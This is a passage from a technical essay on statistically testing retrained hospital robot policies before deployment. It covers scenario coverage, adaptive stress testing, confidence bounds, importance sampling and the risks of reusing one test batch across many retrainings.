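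Higher situation coverage can go with less useful tests. Franco-Vivo simulated pedestrians beside a two-lane road and called a test interesting if a pedestrian entered the car's path while the car could still avoid a collision. The test ended at that moment. When there were few pedestrians, those with better decision-making covered fewer situations because they produced an interesting test sooner. Whether the collision is avoidable also matters for a gate, because a patient who steps out ten centimetres in front of a moving robot tests its brakes more than its policy.

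### How many combinations of factors?

*A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (Mühlenstädt and Bause, 2026) reports that developers of self-driving cars usually argue coverage for one factor at a time, or for combinations of two or three. Testing every combination of all the factors quickly takes too many scenarios. Suppose the hospital varies eight factors in the first family: the person's distance, speed, direction, age and visibility, the number of bystanders, the floor surface and the robot's load. With four levels of each, there are 4<sup>8</sup>, or 65,536, full combinations.

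Covering every pair of values takes far fewer scenarios, because each scenario contains many pairs at once. The eight factors form 28 pairs of factors, each with 16 combinations of values, so there are 448 pairs of values to cover. One scenario contains 28 of them. The same calculation works for triples:

$$\frac{\binom{8}{2}\times 4^2}{\binom{8}{2}} = \frac{448}{28} = 16, \qquad \frac{\binom{8}{3}\times 4^3}{\binom{8}{3}} = \frac{3584}{56} = 64$$

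The team therefore needs at least 16 scenarios to cover every pair and at least 64 to cover every triple. The true minimum for eight factors is somewhat higher. If 16 scenarios covered every pair of values, each pair would occur exactly once, so any two scenarios could share a value on at most one factor. But each scenario would share its value on each of the eight factors with three others. Those would have to be 24 different scenarios, and only 15 others exist. Software can search for small sets that meet the requirement, but it must also exclude impossible combinations, such as a patient who is lying on the floor and walking quickly.

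Pairwise coverage misses failures that need three or more conditions together. Suppose the candidate fails to stop only for a wheelchair user in dim light when the robot is fully loaded. Even if a batch of 24 scenarios covers every pair, it contains at most 1,344 of the 3,584 possible triples of conditions (37.5%). If each of the hospital's 200 trials per family uses a different scenario, the trials can cover every triple, but at most 78% of the combinations of four.

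A batch that covers every triple can still miss a failure that occurs between two chosen levels, such as at a distance of 2.5 metres when the levels are 2 and 3, or one that depends on the order of events. A single run of each combination will also often miss a violation that happens only one time in ten.

### Did the critical event happen?

A scenario file that specifies a patient stepping out provides evidence about the robot only if the patient steps out during the trial and the policy has a chance to respond. *LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measures both conditions in a benchmark of 8,000 pairs of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Both runs in a pair start identically and use the same actions up to a certain moment. Then, in one run, the target moves, the camera shifts, an obstacle appears, or one of five other events occurs. The other run continues undisturbed, so a difference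 in outcome comes from the event and not from a harder starting position.

The event happens only when the arm first comes close to a chosen object. Trigger coverage is the share of cases in which the event occurred, and response coverage is the share in which the policy then received a new observation. Across fourteen policies, these figures ranged from 87.7% to 96.6%. The events reduced success by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points and caused policies to fail between 20.8% and 56.1% of the tasks they had completed undisturbed.

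Zhang, Jin and colleagues include cases without an event when they calculate success rates, which is sensible because an arm that never reaches its object normally fails the task. In a gate that counts violations, the same choice would favour the candidate, because a robot that takes another corridor and never meets the patient commits no violation and appears to pass. If the event failed to occur in 12.3% of the hospital's 200 trials with people, about 25 of the apparent passes would have tested nothing. Testers should report these trials separately and run replacements under a rule fixed in advance. They should also investigate a candidate that avoids the event much more often than the incumbent, since it may have learned to avoid the task.

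Response coverage matters because many policies choose several movements at once and finish them before receiving a new observation. In LIBERO-MAX, the six policies with detailed records carried out an average of 2 to 7.5 movements after the event that they had chosen before it. If the hospital robot hits a patient during such a delay, that is still a violation, but the team should look for the cause in both the policy's weights and how often it receives new observations.

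The timing of the event also changes what a scenario tests, and two versions with the same factor values can differ greatly in difficulty. One policy completed 68.2% of tasks with the original camera view, 12.4% when the camera moved partway through and 1.3% when it had moved before the start. Automatic checks confirmed that the altered scenes were physically valid, but people had not finished checking that the tasks were still feasible, so some failures may have been unavoidable.

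Simulators that generate their scenes with a learned model may also fail to produce what the tester requested. A request for a pedestrian crossing on a rainy night might produce a daytime street with only cars. *WM-Cov* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates requested coverage, realised coverage and valid coverage. If the hospital requests 40 conditions, 34 of them occur, and 30 occur without simulator errors or repetition of earlier cases, its valid coverage is 75%.

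Cui and colleagues made 360 requests to a driving simulator of this kind, using two driving programs, and 304 produced complete runs. Longer runs failed more often, with 97% of the 5-second requests completed but only 72% of the 7.5-second ones. In one group of 15 requests, the simulator left partial files but no response from the driving program, and a careless analyst could have counted these as 15 drives without a collision.

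Errors in the simulation can also look like dangerous behaviour. In another set of 1,219 simulated events, Cui and colleagues classed 690 as artefacts, such as an emergency stop caused by a break in the map. When they selected 100 events purely to maximise coverage, 58 were artefacts and only 17 were real failures of the driving system. Their own selection rule found 99 real failures and no artefacts, with slightly lower coverage. This result is less impressive because the rule subtracts points for events already labelled as likely artefacts. The labels are also uncertain. In a check of 141 events, only 41% of the labels matched exactly, mostly because of disagreement over which failures were duplicates, although the artefact labels all matched.

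### Ways to choose the scenarios

Random sampling draws scenarios in proportion to how often they occur in service. It is the simplest basis for estimating how often the robot will commit a violation, but most trials cover ordinary events. If one encounter in 5,000 involves a patient on the floor, a random batch of 200 has only a 4% chance of including one.

Experts can add the fallen patient by hand, but they can choose only what they imagine, and they tend to choose typical versions of it. *ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) unintentionally illustrates this. It describes a deployment gate for robot arms from AgentAI, where Kim works. The gate has 68 prepared scenarios (20 normal, 15 edge cases, 10 adversarial and 23 with random variations), and a policy must meet five criteria at once, including at least 92% successful grasps and no collisions. A conventional scripted controller completed all 68 scenarios.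 When Kim ran a scripted controller on the same model of arm in 10,000 trials spread evenly over the possible conditions, it succeeded in only 33.3%. The prepared scenarios revealed none of these failures, although the 33.3% doesn't predict performance in service because the wider range includes extremes that a factory might never see.

Kim also ran seven learned policies on the 68 scenarios, and none completed any of them. One policy had scored 97.65% on a standard benchmark in another simulator. A batch that every policy fails completely can keep them all out of service, but its success rate can't show whether retraining made a policy better or worse.

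Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to search automatically for likely failures (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2020, *Adaptive Stress Testing*). The learner controls conditions such as a pedestrian's movement or sensor noise, and earns more reward for causing a failure through probable events than through bizarre ones. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) reports two weaknesses: the method tends to find scenarios in which failure is unavoidable, and it keeps finding the same types.

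Reuel, Koren and colleagues (2022), in *Using Adaptive Stress Testing to Identify Paths to Ethical Dilemmas*, apply adaptive stress testing to ethics. The accompanying slides, Reuel (2022), *Using AST to Identify Paths to Ethical Dilemmas*, define an action as unethical if it violates any rule in a given set, and a dilemma as a situation in which every available action violates at least one rule. The search treats a dilemma as the failure and looks for the most likely paths to it, because the aim is to avoid dilemmas rather than solve them.

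This changes where a scenario should start. In the hospital, a search might show that two urgent calls usually clash after the robot has accepted a long linen run with a low battery. The batch could then start ten minutes earlier and test whether the robot charges first. The idea is untested because the slides contain only a plan for a toy simulator, with no results. According to the slides, the method also needs well-defined rules for each context and ignores the later effects of an action.

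Another option is to sample near the border between success and failure, where a small change in conditions is most likely to change the outcome. Kim did this with the scripted controller, first running 10,000 trials across eight parameters, including friction, the object's mass and the number of obstacles. Kim then divided the range of each continuous parameter into ten parts, kept the span in which 30 to 70% of trials succeeded, and ran another 10,000 trials there. Success rose to 63.9%, which gave a more even mix of successes and failures to learn from. All 30,000 trials, including 10,000 on a second arm, took less than 14 hours on a single workstation.

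The measured benefit was small, and it isn't clear how much of it came from sampling near the border. Kim trained a statistical model to predict failure and scored it by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random failed trial as riskier than a random successful one. The AUC was 0.754 with only the first stage and 0.780 with both, but the model trained on both stages had twice as much data. Kim also reports an AUC of 0.754 for 20,000 evenly spread trials, the same as for 10,000, but doesn't explain whether those 20,000 trials were run.

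Kim also fitted a curve for the friction μ at which the arm succeeds half of the time with an object of mass *m* in kilograms:

$$\mu^*(m) = \frac{1.469 + 0.419m}{3.691 - 1.400m}$$

For a 0.1 kg object, this gives a friction of 0.43, which matches Kim's figure. For a 1 kg object, it gives 0.82, but Kim states 0.62, where the fitted model predicts success in only about 39% of trials. Anyone who uses such a curve to set an operating limit should recalculate it first. A border at 50% success is also a poor limit for a gate that requires 92%.

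For an ethical gate, the bigger problem is choosing which border to search near. In Kim's trials, most low-friction failures were harmless in themselves, because the arm only ran out of time or dropped the object. Collisions were the most common failure only at high friction, where the arm usually succeeded. A search near the border of task success would therefore concentrate on slow or clumsy robots and neglect dangerous ones. The hospital should look for the border between violation and no violation, and repeat the search after every retraining because each policy has its own border.

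A sensible batch uses all of these methods but keeps their results separate. The team can estimate a violation rate directly from the random scenarios, but must reweight the selected cases before using them for this. Searches such as SEED-SET, which also takes stakeholders' preferences into account, are better for finding new kinds of violation. The pass rule should limit how long a search may run and how improbable its scenarios may be, since a long enough search will probably find a violation in any policy.

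### How much is still unseen?

Incident and service logs can also give a rough estimate of what is missing from them. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's, uses the number of types that have occurred exactly once. Suppose the hospital sorts 200 logged situations into types and finds 12 types with a single example each. The estimated chance that the next situation will be of a new type is

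$$\frac{f_1}{N} = \frac{12}{200} = 6\%$$

where *f*<sub>1</sub> is the number of types seen once and *N* the number of situations.

Of the 200 situations in the hospital's log, 12 are each the only example of their type. Any of those 12 would have been new to the log if it had come last, so about 6% of situations at this stage of logging are of a type not yet recorded. If the robot meets 50 situations a day of the kind being logged, the hospital should expect about three a day, at first, that fit no type in its log.

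The estimate depends on how finely the team sorts situations into types. If every combination of patient, corridor and lighting is a separate type, nearly all 200 situations will be unique and the estimate will approach 100%. If the only types are "person present" and "no person present", the estimate will probably be zero. The team should fix the types before counting, and make them fine enough that two situations of the same type call for the same response. The estimate also assumes that future situations will come from the same mix as the logged ones, which fails if the hospital opens a children's ward or the candidate moves differently. It doesn't measure how dangerous the new situations will be.

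### Can coverage be complete?

A team can prove that its batch triggers every line of every written rule, or includes every pair of values of eight factors, but not that it covers everything the robot will meet, because someone had to choose the factors. If nobody listed reflections, a batch of 65,536 scenarios can have full coverage of the listed factors and still not show whether the robot mistakes its reflection for a person. ISO 21448 allows for this problem by separating hazardous scenarios that developers know about from those they don't and requiring work on both, according to Hodge and colleagues. Franco-Vivo likewise concludes that no single method can adequately cover a whole system.

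One could object that coverage figures then do more harm than good. A manager who sees "100%" may stop asking questions, and a team with a coverage target may fill the gaps with the scenarios that are easiest to generate, as the 58 artefacts in Cui and colleagues' selection suggest.

Measuring coverage is useful mainly because it reveals untested cases, since a high score is only weak evidence that the robot is safe. If the coverage table shows no scenario that combines a wheelchair user with dim light, the team can quickly add one. Without the table, the team might discover the omission only after an accident.

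Cui and colleagues propose stopping when new runs add little coverage and no new types of failure, the estimated failure rate is precise enough, few runs are artefacts, and no required case is missing. The hospital could use a similar rule while it builds the batch with the incumbent. It shouldn't use that rule to decide when to stop testing a candidate, because a lucky run of passes could end the test early.

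For the hospital robot, a defensible minimum would include every exception to every written rule, every recorded incident, every pair of factor values within a family, and every triple among the factors that the hazard analysis links to injury. The critical event must have occurred in each of these trials. The hospital should list any remaining gaps in writing and decide for each whether to build the scenario, restrict the robot or accept the risk. For example, if the simulator can't represent a patient who grabs the robot for balance, the hospital could keep the new policy off the rehabilitation ward until staff have tested that case with the physical robot.

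## How many trials are needed?

The number of trials a gate needs depends mainly on how rare a violation it has to catch. Even a batch that includes every situation the hospital has thought of can miss a violation that the robot commits only occasionally. A candidate that stops for a patient on the floor 99 times out of 100 will almost certainly pass if the team runs that scenario once.

### What a clean batch shows

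Call the violation rate *p*. If the trials are independent, so that the result of one doesn't change the chances in another, a candidate gets through *n* of them without a violation with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The upper confidence bound is the rate at which a clean batch would have only a 5% chance of happening:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

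Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3 and, for small *p*, the logarithm of 1 − *p* is very close to −*p*. For the hospital robot, 200 clean trials give a bound of 1.49%, and 600 give 0.50%.

The 95% confidence describes the method, not any one candidate. If a candidate's true failure rate were above 1.49%, fewer than 5% of batches of 200 trials would have no failures. But a candidate with no failures in its batch doesn't necessarily have a 95% chance of being below 1.49%, because that chance also depends on how often retraining produces bad candidates.

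Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, prove that a test of this kind wrongly accepts an unsafe policy no more often than the error rate the user chooses. The bound depends only on that error rate, the number of trials and the number of failures, so a humanoid with a huge neural network needs no more trials than a cart with a simple controller. The guarantee assumes that the trials are independent draws from one distribution and that the simulator behaves exactly like the real system. Vincent and colleagues admit that neither assumption will ever hold exactly in practice.

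A small batch can easily miss a fault. If the candidate commits a violation in 1% of trials, the probability of seeing no violations in 200 trials is 0.99<sup>200</sup>, or 13%. Running all 600 trials doesn't help if the fault appears only around people, because the 400 trials in the other two families can't reveal it.

### Allowing some violations

Requiring zero violations also rejects many good candidates. A policy that commits a violation once in 1,000 trials on average has a 45% chance of failing the hospital's 600-trial gate. To reject fewer good candidates without loosening the bound, the team can run more trials and allow a small number of violations.

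The Clopper–Pearson bound, which C. J. Clopper and E. S. Pearson published in 1934, extends the same reasoning to this case. If the batch contains *k* violations, the bound is the rate *p* at which *k* or fewer would have only a 5% chance:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}p^j(1-p)^{n-j} = 0.05$$

When *k* = 0, this is the formula for a clean batch. Software solves it for other values of *k*, usually using the beta distribution. One violation in 200 trials raises the bound from 1.49% to 2.35%, and two raise it to 3.11%.

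If the hospital wants a bound of 1%, it could choose any of these rules:

| Violations allowed | Trials needed | Chance that a policy with a true rate of 0.1% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% |

The team has to choose the row before testing. If it runs 299 trials, finds one violation and then decides to continue to 473, it gives the candidate a second chance to pass. Allowing this means that a policy with a true violation rate of 1% would pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. If the rule allows no violations, the team can stop at the first one, since the candidate has already failed.

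The bound treats all violations alike, but the hospital may not want to. It might allow one late message to a waiting ward and still reject any candidate that hits a patient. Even a violation that the rule allows is worth investigating, because replaying the trial may show what went wrong.

### Several bounds at once

The hospital may want to report a separate bound for each scenario family. Each has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one of the three is wrong could be as high as 15%. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error among the claims. Each family then has an error rate of 0.05/3, and the bound for 200 clean trials becomes

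$$1 - \left(\frac{0.05}{3}\right)^{1/200} = 2.03\%$$

The pass decision doesn't need this correction. A candidate with a failure rate above 1.49% in one family must still pass that family's 200 trials, and it has less than a 5% chance of doing so, however well it performs in the other two. The correction is for a team that will publish all three bounds whatever the results.

Correcting for multiple comparisons can change whether a policy passes. In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) ran each learned policy through 10,000 simulated episodes and counted an episode as a failure if the policy missed its goal or exceeded its safety allowance. They accepted a policy only if the upper bound on its failure rate was at most 5%. To correct for testing nine combinations of sensor and motor noise, they divided a 10% error rate among them. A policy for a simulated car failed in 4.60% of episodes,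 but its upper bound was 5.10%, so they rejected it. Without the correction, the bound would have been about 4.9% and the policy would have passed.

Vincent and colleagues show that a team also needs a correction when it tests several candidates and keeps the best. Reusing the same scenarios to decide whether each successive retrained policy passes creates a related but harder problem.

### From a rate to a ward

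A violation rate of 1.49% can still mean frequent violations in a busy hospital. If a robot there faces 50 situations a day like those in the batch, 200 clean trials can't rule out an average of 50 × 0.0149, or about 0.74, violations per day. Even the bound from 600 trials allows one every four days.

The hospital might prefer to start from the number of violations it could accept. One violation per robot per year is one in 18,250 situations, and bounding the rate below that takes about 54,700 trials without a violation. If the hospital has 20 robots and wants at most one violation a year among all of them, it needs about 1.1 million such trials.

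Simulation may make the smaller of these numbers practical. At the speed of Kim's robot-arm simulations, one workstation would finish 54,700 trials in a little over a day. Simulating a robot controlled by a large neural network in a corridor full of people would be slower, but the team could use more computers.

An oracle that is accurate enough for 600 trials may not be accurate enough for 54,700. If it wrongly reports a violation in one harmless trial out of 10,000, it will report five or six false violations on average over 54,700 trials, and a perfect robot will almost certainly fail. If the oracle overlooks half of the real violations, the bound on the true rate doubles. If it never recognises one type of violation, such as startling a patient from behind, no number of clean trials can bound how often that type happens.

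### Which trials count

The bound applies only to the distribution from which the team drew its trials. If the batch gives every walking speed between 0.2 and 1.5 metres per second the same probability, the bound holds for a hospital where walking speeds are spread evenly over that range. For the bound to apply to deployment, the probabilities in the trials have to match those on the wards. Vincent and colleagues tested their bounds on simulated robots in which only the starting position and motion were random, so their results don't cover variation in anything else.

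A hand-picked batch of scenarios gives no bound on the failure rate in deployment, even if the candidate passes every trial, because the scenarios weren't sampled from the situations that arise on the wards. If experts know which cases are difficult for the robot, and it passes those, it should plausibly do at least as well in ordinary service. But with learned policies, experts often don't know this. Kim's prepared scenarios missed the failures of even a scripted controller.

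Hand-picked scenarios are still necessary for coverage, but the team should leave them out when calculating the bound. If 400 of the hospital's 600 trials come from incident reports, written rules and searches for failures, only the other 200 count toward it, and the bound is 1.49% instead of 0.50%.

The bound also depends on the mix of families. The bound of 0.50% applies when each family makes up a third of the situations. If 90% of the sensitive situations on the wards involve people, the undetected violations could all be in that family, where the bound is 1.49%. The bound for service is then 0.9 × 1.49%, or 1.34%.

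Repeated runs of the same scenario are usually not independent. Teams often write a few scenarios and run each with several seeds, the numbers that determine the simulator's random values. If the robot stops for a patient in a corridor with one seed, it will probably do so with the next. *Physical AI* warns that trials of physical robots can also be correlated through shared setups and operators.

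Survey statisticians correct for this with a design effect. Let *m* be the number of trials per scenario and ρ the correlation between two trials of the same scenario, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they always agree. The number of independent trials that the batch is worth is then

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With 20 randomly drawn scenarios, 10 seeds each and a correlation of 0.5, the hospital's 200 trials are equivalent to about 36 independent trials (200/5.5). If all 200 are clean, the bound is about 8%, more than five times the 1.49% a team would report if it ignored the clustering.

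This correction is approximate, because the formula describes the variance of an average and not the chance of a clean batch. The team also can't estimate the correlation from a clean batch, in which every trial has the same result. It would have to use earlier batches that did contain violations. A more cautious method needs no correlation at all. The team counts each scenario as one trial, which is clean only if all ten runs are clean. Twenty clean scenarios then give a bound of 13.9%. (*Physical AI* gives a lower limit of 83.2% for 20 successes in 20 trials, which corresponds to a failure bound of 16.8%, because it uses a two-sided interval.)

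It is better to draw 200 different scenarios and run each one once. Extra seeds are useful for studying one scenario closely, but ten are too few even for that, because ten runs without a failure show only that the failure rate in that scenario is below 26%. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark for robot arms, also uses ten runs per task, but it treats single-task results as rough indications and recommends at least 100 runs for conclusions about one task.

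### Is the candidate worse than the incumbent?

A relative pass rule needs enough trials to tell two policies apart. If the incumbent commits a violation in 1% of trials and the candidate in 2%, the hospital would have twice as many incidents after the update. To detect this difference, the team needs the following number of trials for each policy:

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[0.01(0.99)+0.02(0.98)\big]}{(0.02-0.01)^2} \approx 2{,}300$$

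The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of reporting a difference in either direction when there is none, and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, the chance of detecting the difference when it is real. With 200 trials per policy, the team would expect two violations from the incumbent and four from the candidate, but more than a quarter of the time the candidate would show as many violations as the incumbent or fewer.

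Robotics studies often use far fewer trials. *Physical AI* calculates that distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one, a much larger difference, takes about 356 independent trials per policy. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of research on robot hands, gives an example with 20 trials per policy in which one policy's success rate was 18 percentage points higher, but there was still more than a one-in-ten chance that it was the worse policy.

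The team can save trials by pairing them, running both policies in the same scenarios with the same random values. (These are separate from the paired trials that compare simulation with the physical robot.) Scenarios in which both policies behave well, or both commit a violation, don't help to rank them. McNemar's test uses only the scenarios where the results differ and checks whether they split more unevenly than fair coin flips would be likely to. If the candidate alone commits a violation in 18 scenarios and the incumbent alone in 6, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 2% of the time.

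Pairing saves more trials when the two policies fail in the same scenarios more often. In the best case, the candidate repeats all the incumbent's violations and adds as many new ones, and about 800 pairs are enough to detect the rise from 1% to 2%. If the two policies fail in unrelated scenarios, the team needs about 2,300 pairs, and pairing saves no trials.

A team shouldn't adopt a candidate merely because a test found no significant difference. Small tests rarely detect a difference even when there is one, so this rule would reward the team for testing less. A non-inferiority test instead requires evidence that the candidate is not unacceptably worse. The team sets a margin beforehand for how much worse it would tolerate, and adopts the candidate only if the confidence bound on the difference stays within that margin. ROBO-COP's rule also has margins, but it applies them to observed rates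 without allowing for chance.

*Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* (2026) contains a worked example from simulated warehouses. The experimenters tested how far they could reduce messages between robots without losing more than five percentage points of task success. They ran each reduced policy and a full-communication reference in the same 3,000 scenarios, none of which they had used to select the policies. They computed an exact lower bound on the share of scenarios that only the reduced policy completed, and subtracted an exact upper bound on the share that only the reference completed.

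In the largest warehouse, the reference succeeded in 99.10% of scenarios and the policy that had looked best in earlier runs succeeded in 94.70%. The difference of 4.4 points was within the margin, but the policy failed because the upper bound on the loss, 6.2 points, exceeded it. A policy that sent slightly more messages succeeded in 96.33% of scenarios and passed, with an upper bound of 4.4 points. Failing this test doesn't prove that a policy is too weak, as the study points out.

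A margin of five points would be far too wide for violations that the incumbent commits 1% of the time, because it would let the rate rise to 6%. With a margin of half a point and a one-sided error rate of 5%, the hospital would need about 4,900 unpaired trials per policy for an 80% chance of passing a candidate whose true violation rate is also 1%.

Two other methods can reduce the number of trials needed. In a sequential test, evaluators check the results as they come in and stop once the evidence is strong enough, using thresholds adjusted for the repeated checks. *Physical AI* reports that one such test reduced the number of trials by up to 32%. Graded scores also help because they record more about each trial than pass or fail. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* describes a difference that took 80 trials to establish when each was scored as a success or failure, and 18 with a continuous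 score.

For the hospital, a graded score might be the smallest distance between the robot and a patient. It could show early that the candidate passes people more closely than the incumbent did. But a candidate might keep a greater distance on average and still hit patients more often, so the team would also have to count violations.

### Rare situations and importance sampling

If a patient is on the floor in one encounter out of 5,000, random sampling would need about 5,000 trials to produce a single example. Importance sampling lets the team test such situations much more often than they occur, then corrects for this by giving each result a weight. The estimated violation rate is

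$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i\,\frac{f(x_i)}{g(x_i)}$$

Here *v*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if trial *i* contained a violation and 0 if it didn't. Scenario *x*<sub>i</sub> has probability *f* in service and *g* in the test.

Suppose the team runs 1,000 trials and puts a patient on the floor in half of them. Each of those 500 trials has a weight of (1/5,000)/(1/2), or 0.0004. If the robot commits a violation in 50 of them and in none of the other trials, the estimated violation rate is 50 × 0.0004/1,000, or 2 in 100,000 situations. At 50 sensitive situations a day, that is about one violation every 2.7 years. With random sampling, the team would have needed 50,000 trials, on average, to see one such violation.

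The estimate is accurate only if the weights are. If staff underreport these falls and patients are actually on the floor in one encounter out of 500, the true rate is ten times the estimate. Weighting also can't correct for a situation that occurs on the wards but is missing from the test. Very uneven weights are risky too, because a single violation in a situation that is common on the wards but rare in the test can dominate the estimate. The team can weight the results of an automatic search for failures only if it knows how likely the search was to choose each scenario.

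Importance sampling also helps much less with an upper bound than with an estimate. The other 500 trials in the example represent nearly all of the robot's work, and 500 clean trials bound the violation rate in that work at only 0.6%, which is 300 times the estimated contribution from patients on the floor. The team has learned less about ordinary encounters than it would have from 1,000 random trials, because it used half of its trials on a danger it already knew about. The method works best when the team has good reason to think that nearly all violations come from the situations it tests more often.

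### The limits of testing

Long before robots had learned policies, safety engineers argued that testing alone can't establish very low failure rates. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered the requirement that critical aircraft systems have fewer than one catastrophic failure in 10<sup>9</sup> hours. Suppose software has run for *t*<sub>0</sub> hours without failing, its failure rate is constant, and nobody has any other evidence about it. The probability that it runs for another *t* hours without failing is then

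$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

This probability is one half when *t* equals *t*<sub>0</sub>, so engineers must already have watched the software run for 10<sup>9</sup> hours to have even odds of another 10<sup>9</sup> hours without a failure. By the same reasoning, the odds are about even that the hospital could run another 600 trials without a failure. If the simulation is accurate, those odds also apply to the next 600 sensitive situations on the wards, which is 12 days of work.

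Butler and Finelli (1991) calculated in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* how long such tests would take. If a system had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, engineers running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure. That one failure would still give only a very imprecise estimate of the failure rate.

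Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the formula for the hospital's clean batch to self-driving cars, with miles in place of trials. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that they do no worse, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years of continuous driving. Estimating their death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, because that much precision requires about 96 deaths.

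*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that these and similar studies used the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. The objection doesn't affect the figure of 275 million miles, which comes from the binomial distribution. It also matters little for the figure of 8.8 billion miles, because the normal distribution is a reasonable approximation with 96 events.

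Simulation makes many more trials practical, because each one costs little and injures nobody. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, looked back at their earlier work and agreed that faster computers had made very long tests feasible. But they pointed out that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test equipment and the oracle can be trusted. They also denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system, the evidence and the confidence required. For the hospital robot, 54,700 simulated trials are probably feasible, and the weakest part of the argument is more likely to be the simulated patients or the oracle than the number of trials.

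### Can earlier evidence replace some of the trials?

The calculations so far use no prior knowledge about the candidate. A Bayesian would argue that the team usually has some, and that it should reduce the number of trials. In a Bayesian analysis, a prior distribution represents what the team believes about the violation rate before testing, and the trials update it.

A prior that treats all rates from 0 to 100% as equally likely barely reduces the number of trials needed. *Memory Without Curation* (2026), a study of memory in robot policies, uses this prior to report success rates. After 200 trials without a failure, it gives an upper limit of 1.48% on the failure rate, compared with 1.49% from the standard formula.

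A stronger prior can greatly reduce the number of trials needed. If the team's evidence is equivalent to 400 clean trials, it needs only about 200 more to reach the limit of 0.50% that would otherwise take 600. But to use this prior, the team must be 95% sure before the first trial that the rate is below about 0.75%, and be able to justify that belief.

Littlewood and Strigini preferred the Bayesian approach, but they found that it requires a strong prior belief when the claim goes far beyond the testing. For example, someone can conclude after 1,000 hours of testing that software will probably run for a million hours without failing only if they more or less believed that before the test. Littlewood and Strigini accepted such strong priors only if there was scientific evidence for them.

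The incumbent policy's safe record was produced with different weights, so it is not direct evidence that the retrained policy is safe. Littlewood and Strigini noticed the same problem with repairs to ordinary software. A repair can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse it can make the program. They saw no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the program for a long time afterwards.

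The team could also rely on the record of its retraining method. If *n* earlier retrainings all produced safe policies, and the team had no opinion about the method beforehand, the probability that the next one is safe is

$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}$$

After ten safe retrainings, the estimated probability that the next one is safe is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance of a bad candidate. This estimate assumes that the next retraining is like the earlier ones. A team that has just added a new kind of data or doubled the length of training can't assume that.

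Good records of past retrainings can reduce the number of trials the hospital needs. Suppose that a retraining either leaves the robot with no violations or damages it so that it commits a violation in 1% of trials. The team wants the chance of damage to be below one in 1,000 after a batch of trials with no violations. If half of all retrainings cause damage, the team needs about 690 violation-free trials. If the records show that only one in 20 does, it needs about 390. But if the damage causes a violation in only one trial out of 10,000, a damaged robot would pass all 390 trials 96% of the time.

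## What happens when the same batch judges one retraining after another?

A hospital that retrains its robot every month also tests it every month, and repeated testing on the same batch of scenarios makes a pass less reliable in two ways. If the team tests enough candidates, a bad one will eventually pass by luck. And if the team uses each failure to improve the next candidate, training gradually fits the policy to the batch, so a pass becomes weaker evidence of how the robot will behave in other situations.

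### Chance passes accumulate

A candidate that commits a violation in 1.5% of situations has a 4.9% chance of getting through 200 fresh trials without one. Suppose twenty candidates in a row are this bad, and the team tests each on newly drawn trials. The chance that at least one of them passes is

$$1-(1-0.049)^{20} \approx 63\%$$

Most retrainings are probably better than that. If only two of the twenty candidates are bad, the chance of a false pass is 9.5%. But teams often test more candidates than they realise. *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer* (Khor and Weng, 2025) describes how engineers usually choose among the many saved versions from one training run by trying several that earned high rewards until one works well on the real robot. A team that puts ten saved versions through the gate has tested ten candidates, even if it thinks of them as one retraining.

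The team can limit the total risk by dividing a single error budget across the whole series of updates, as the Bonferroni correction does for a set of tests. In *Who Improves the Robot?*, a survey of self-improving robots, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) likewise add up the risks of physical violations over successive rounds. They warn that each round's bound must remain valid even though earlier results influence later rounds. The team therefore needs to draw new trials for the gate after freezing each candidate.

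One way to divide a total budget of 5% is to allow the candidate at update *k* an error rate of

$$\alpha_k = \frac{0.05}{k(k+1)}$$

These allowances never add up to more than 0.05, however many updates there are, because 1/(*k*(*k*+1)) equals 1/*k* − 1/(*k*+1) and nearly all the terms cancel. Rejected candidates count as updates too. To show that the violation rate is below 1.5%, the team needs about 244 clean trials at the first update, 600 at the twentieth and 810 at the hundredth. Splitting the 0.05 equally over twenty updates would require only about 400 trials each time, but would leave no allowance for a twenty-first update.

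The stricter tests also reject more good candidates. A policy with a violation rate of 0.1% has a 78% chance of passing the first test but only a 55% chance of passing the twentieth. At the twentieth update, the team could run about 770 trials and allow one violation, which would keep the same protection and raise this policy's chance of passing to 82%. The team could also restart the budget every January, but its 5% limit would then cover only one year.

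### Tests that remain valid whenever the team stops

A team that watches results come in will be tempted to stop testing when they look good. Yu measured the effect by simulating 200,000 comparisons between two equally good robot policies, checking the results after every 100 episodes, up to 1,200. The false improvement rate of an ordinary McNemar test, which should be 5%, was 16.1% when the experimenter could stop at any check.

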